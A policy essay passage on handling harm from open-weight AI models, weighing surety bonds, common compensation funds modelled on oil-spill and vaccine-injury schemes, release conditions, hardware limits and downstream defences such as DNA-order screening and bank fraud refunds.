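| $2 million for six months | $40,000 | $160,000 |
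| $17 million for five years | $3.4 million | $13.6 million |
| $167 million for five years | $33 million | $134 million |

A surety bond would be cheaper for the large company. The start-up might fail to find a surety, as M&K Oil did, or might have to hand over the full amount as collateral. A large bond against harm could therefore mean that only a few rich companies publish models. In Texas, larger drillers took over most of the production that small ones gave up, so the public lost little oil. But if a start-up decided not to publish a free model, perhaps nobody else would publish one in its place.

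Any exemption should cover models that pose little danger, whoever publishes them, rather than small companies. Small companies have the least to lose after an attack, and a bond adds most where a fine would go unpaid. Meta or Google could easily pay a $2 million fine, so making them post the money first would change little. Start-ups could share the cost of a guarantee, as Wyoming's drillers can now do through a bonding pool, although each would then need a way to check that the others had tested their models.

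This kind of bond also works only if someone can stop an unbonded release. Texas can refuse to license a driller who has not posted a bond, and oil wells are hard to hide. Model-hosting sites could check for a bond as they could for an insurance certificate, but an anonymous developer could avoid those sites by sharing the model's files directly between users' computers.

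## What can be done when no one can be made to pay?

Suppose the man who took the retired woman's $80,000 generated his fake face with a Chinese model whose weights he had downloaded and altered. Nobody knows who he is, and he has no savings. The model's publisher has no office, customers or property in the United States, so a U.S. court could not collect from it. No insurer or surety has agreed to pay for harm done with the model. A government that wants to help her or protect the next victim needs measures that don't depend on finding someone to sue.

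### Paying victims from a common fund

In February 2024 a barge called the *Gulfstream* sank off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still don't know who owned it. But the victims could claim from the international oil-spill funds, which pay when a tanker's owner and insurer don't pay in full. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the funds had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly US$6.5 million) by the end of 2025. Victims had claimed US$48.5 million, and the funds had yet to assess about a third of the claims.

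The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. In November 2025 the member countries decided to collect £34.5 million, or about 2.4 pence for each tonne those companies received in 2024.

The American vaccine-injury programme also pays people regardless of who was at fault. A tax of 75 cents a dose funds it, and manufacturers get broad protection from lawsuits in return, according to the policy website PolicyRisk. If an injury is on an official list and meets the list's conditions, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it.

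| | Oil-spill funds | Vaccine-injury programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who finances it | Companies that receive oil by sea | Buyers and makers of vaccines, through the tax |
| Paid to victims | £823 million since 1978 | $5.02 billion since 1988 |
| What a victim has to show | Damage from a tanker's oil | A listed injury, or evidence that the vaccine probably caused it |
| Higher charge for riskier companies | No | No |

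A fund can also be much cheaper to run than a system of lawsuits. *Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that runs the vaccine programme, lists about $650 million in payments to lawyers, or 13 cents for each dollar that went to injured people. Older estimates for American liability as a whole were a dollar or more. The 13 cents excludes the government's own costs, but the gap is still large.

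Claims under the vaccine programme take two to three years on average, however, and about half of those decided have failed. A separate programme covers emergency treatments, including Covid vaccines, but it requires stronger proof and gives people only a year to claim. By June 2026 it had found 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

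The oil funds charge the companies that receive the oil, which have refineries and tanks in the member countries, so they don't have to pursue shipowners abroad. An AI fund could work in a similar way. A government could charge cloud companies and other large businesses for the models they run, including foreign ones. It could also tax a foreign publisher's sales to local customers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Moonshot's income from selling access to its Kimi K3 model has reportedly tripled since the company published the weights. Victims of a fraudster who runs a model on a laptop could still claim from the fund, even though he would pay nothing into it.

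Deciding which losses count would be harder. Oil on a beach is easy to recognise, but the retired woman may have no recording of the call to show that AI was used. It also seems unfair to compensate her and not a neighbour who lost the same amount to someone dressed as a police officer. A fund for all online fraud would avoid that problem but would be very expensive. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, more than three times what the vaccine programme has paid victims in its whole history. Legislators might therefore limit an AI fund to deaths, serious injuries and large disasters, in which case the retired woman would get nothing.

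A flat levy also gives companies little reason to be careful. Suppose an AI fund pays out $1 billion a year, and each developer contributes according to its sales. A developer with 10% of sales could take a precaution that costs $20 million and prevents $50 million of claims. Its own contribution would fall by only $5 million, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. If the fund could charge each developer for the harm its models did, the same precaution would save the developer $50 million.

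The fund usually couldn't trace a claim to a model, but it could charge more for models that tests show to be riskier, as American deposit insurance has done with riskier banks since 1993. It would have to collect the extra charge for published weights before their release. That works only if the government can reach the publisher, so the levy on local hosts would have to pay for victims of models from publishers it can't reach. The oil funds face a similar problem with tankers that avoid proper insurance. At a meeting in November 2025, several delegations warned that the growing fleet carrying Russian oil put the funds' finances at risk, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

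### Conditions on publishing weights

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, a government that can enforce rules against the developer can prevent anyone from copying them. Özcan and colleagues propose release conditions that get stricter as models become more capable. A developer might have to add safeguards before releasing a fairly dangerous model, and might be allowed to share the weights of the most dangerous models only with verified users for approved purposes. Sharing weights this way is fragile because a single user could leak them to the public.

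American officials began to consider the question seriously after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Sharma reports that they considered putting the company on a trade blacklist and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were also possible. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations objected in an open letter, published by Microsoft (2026), arguing that open-weight models make advanced AI more widely available and give Americans more control over technology they rely on. OpenAI signed a few days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Some signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models.

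By December Congress had three serious proposals before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before release.

Such a law would probably be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. The Supreme Court required such protections in 1965, when it ruled on a Maryland law that required a licence to show a film. It held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case for a ban. Sharma doubts that even a ban on downloading Chinese models would be lawful. The restrictions Congress has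 passed apply to what the government itself buys and uses.

The main objection is that foreign publishers can ignore an American rule. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi won't wait for Washington to settle its policy and will use whatever is available, which is increasingly Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the United States to develop safer open models of its own. These could help honest businesses that would otherwise choose a less safe model, but fraudsters will still use whichever model suits them best.

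China may impose restrictions for its own reasons. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to allow free release of basic models, review the most advanced ones for security, and keep the most sensitive ones in the country. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to AI models, including by barring public release. Beijing later announced draft export controls. If the United States and China both restrict their most dangerous models, the objection about foreign publishers becomes much weaker. But neither government is likely to restrict face generators.

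An American rule acting alone makes a difference only when an American developer is about to publish something more dangerous than anything already released abroad. General-purpose models don't currently meet that condition, since the best open one is Chinese, but a specialised model, such as one trained to design viruses, easily could. A narrow rule for such models would hinder honest users little, whereas a broad one would mostly push them towards Chinese models.

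### Limits built into the infrastructure

Hu and Rong would rely less on telling people what to do and more on building systems in which forbidden actions fail. They compare this to a barrier between the lanes of a road, which works whether or not a driver knows the traffic laws. One of their examples is ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for hiring AI agents. The customer's payment goes into a smart contract, which releases it only after an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job. The contract can also reject agents with a poor reputation, and neither step requires anyone to know who runs the agent.

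The standard is not yet widely used, and it would control only agents whose operators choose to use it. The fraudster in the retired woman's case has no reason to do so. To stop him, the limit would have to be built into his laptop, perhaps as a chip that blocks unapproved models.

Nvidia tried something simpler in 2021, when it halved the speed at which a new graphics card could mine ether, to keep the cards for video gamers. Weeks later it accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had found a way around later versions too. A limit on AI would be harder to design. Mining ether was a single recognisable calculation, whereas a chip does much the same arithmetic to generate a fake face for fraud as to generate a film. People would also take years to replace the laptops they already own, which would not have the limit.

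Somebody would have to build these limits, and Hu and Rong name the makers of secure chips, the people who maintain blockchains, and the bodies that certify products. Most companies would do so only if a law required it. Such a law would be another conduct rule, as Hu and Rong largely accept, but enforcing it would mean finding fewer people. This is the best argument for their approach, and it is strongest for chips, which come from a handful of large companies. It is weaker for blockchains, because users who dislike a new rule can leave.

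In 2016, a thief took about $50 million of ether from an investment fund called The DAO. Ethereum's developers changed the ledger to return the money, after a vote in which the holders of only a small share of all ether took part. Some users rejected the change and left, keeping the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

Hu and Rong set four conditions for using this kind of power:

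- Legitimacy means that the designers have proper authority to impose the limit, which elected legislators normally provide.
- Contestability means that people can challenge the limit and get it changed.
- Transparency requires a plain explanation of what the limit does, as well as public code.
- Non-domination means that no company or group can use the limit to exercise arbitrary power over others.

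The 2016 vote had weak legitimacy, but people who disagreed could keep using the old ledger. A chip that restricted which models its owner could run would be much harder to escape. The company or government that kept the list of approved models could use it against competitors or critics. A legislature would therefore need very good evidence that the restriction worked before requiring it, and the evidence so far falls far short.

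### Making misuse do less damage

People who misuse a model usually need something else as well. A fraudster needs a way to receive money, a hacker needs an unrepaired flaw, and someone making a toxin needs DNA. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers give too little attention to the places where AI interacts with the real world, such as identity checks and security controls. Defences there can work against misuse of any model, whoever published it.

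The best-measured recent example concerns companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had used open-source AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. The companies' screening software missed many of them. The team then worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to remain harmful. The team did not make the proteins, so it had to predict which ones would remain harmful. A criminal could also look for a company that doesn't screen, so screening would work well only if governments required it.

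Software companies can similarly fix flaws that AI might help hackers find, but their customers have to install the updates. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack two months before the attack began in May 2017. It still disrupted British hospitals, because many of their computers didn't have the update. A hospital with old equipment and no technical staff may not finish installing updates in the few months before open models catch up with closed ones at hacking.

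Britain has gone further than most countries in making banks responsible for fraud. Since October 2024, banks there have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money within the country. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so both have a reason to look for suspicious accounts. In Britain the retired woman would probably have recovered nearly everything, and nobody would have needed to know which model made the face. She would have had no right to this refund if she had sent the money abroad, or if she had bought cryptocurrency with it and sent that to the fraudster.

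It is less clear that the British rule prevents fraud. The industry body UK Finance counted 8% fewer of these frauds in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose 12% to about £257 million. Other things changed over the same period, and banks were already refunding many victims voluntarily before the rule.

When a teenager's classmate makes sexual images of her and they spread online, removing them can reduce the harm even if nobody finds out who made them. Since May 2026, American law has required online platforms to remove such images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, though this can't remove copies from classmates' phones.

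Banks, hospitals and DNA companies pay for most of these defences, while the publishers whose models make the defences more necessary pay very little. A levy on AI companies could cover part of the cost. The oil-spill funds already pay to prevent further pollution, as well as for the damage. An AI fund could likewise pay to update a small hospital's computers before anyone attacks them.
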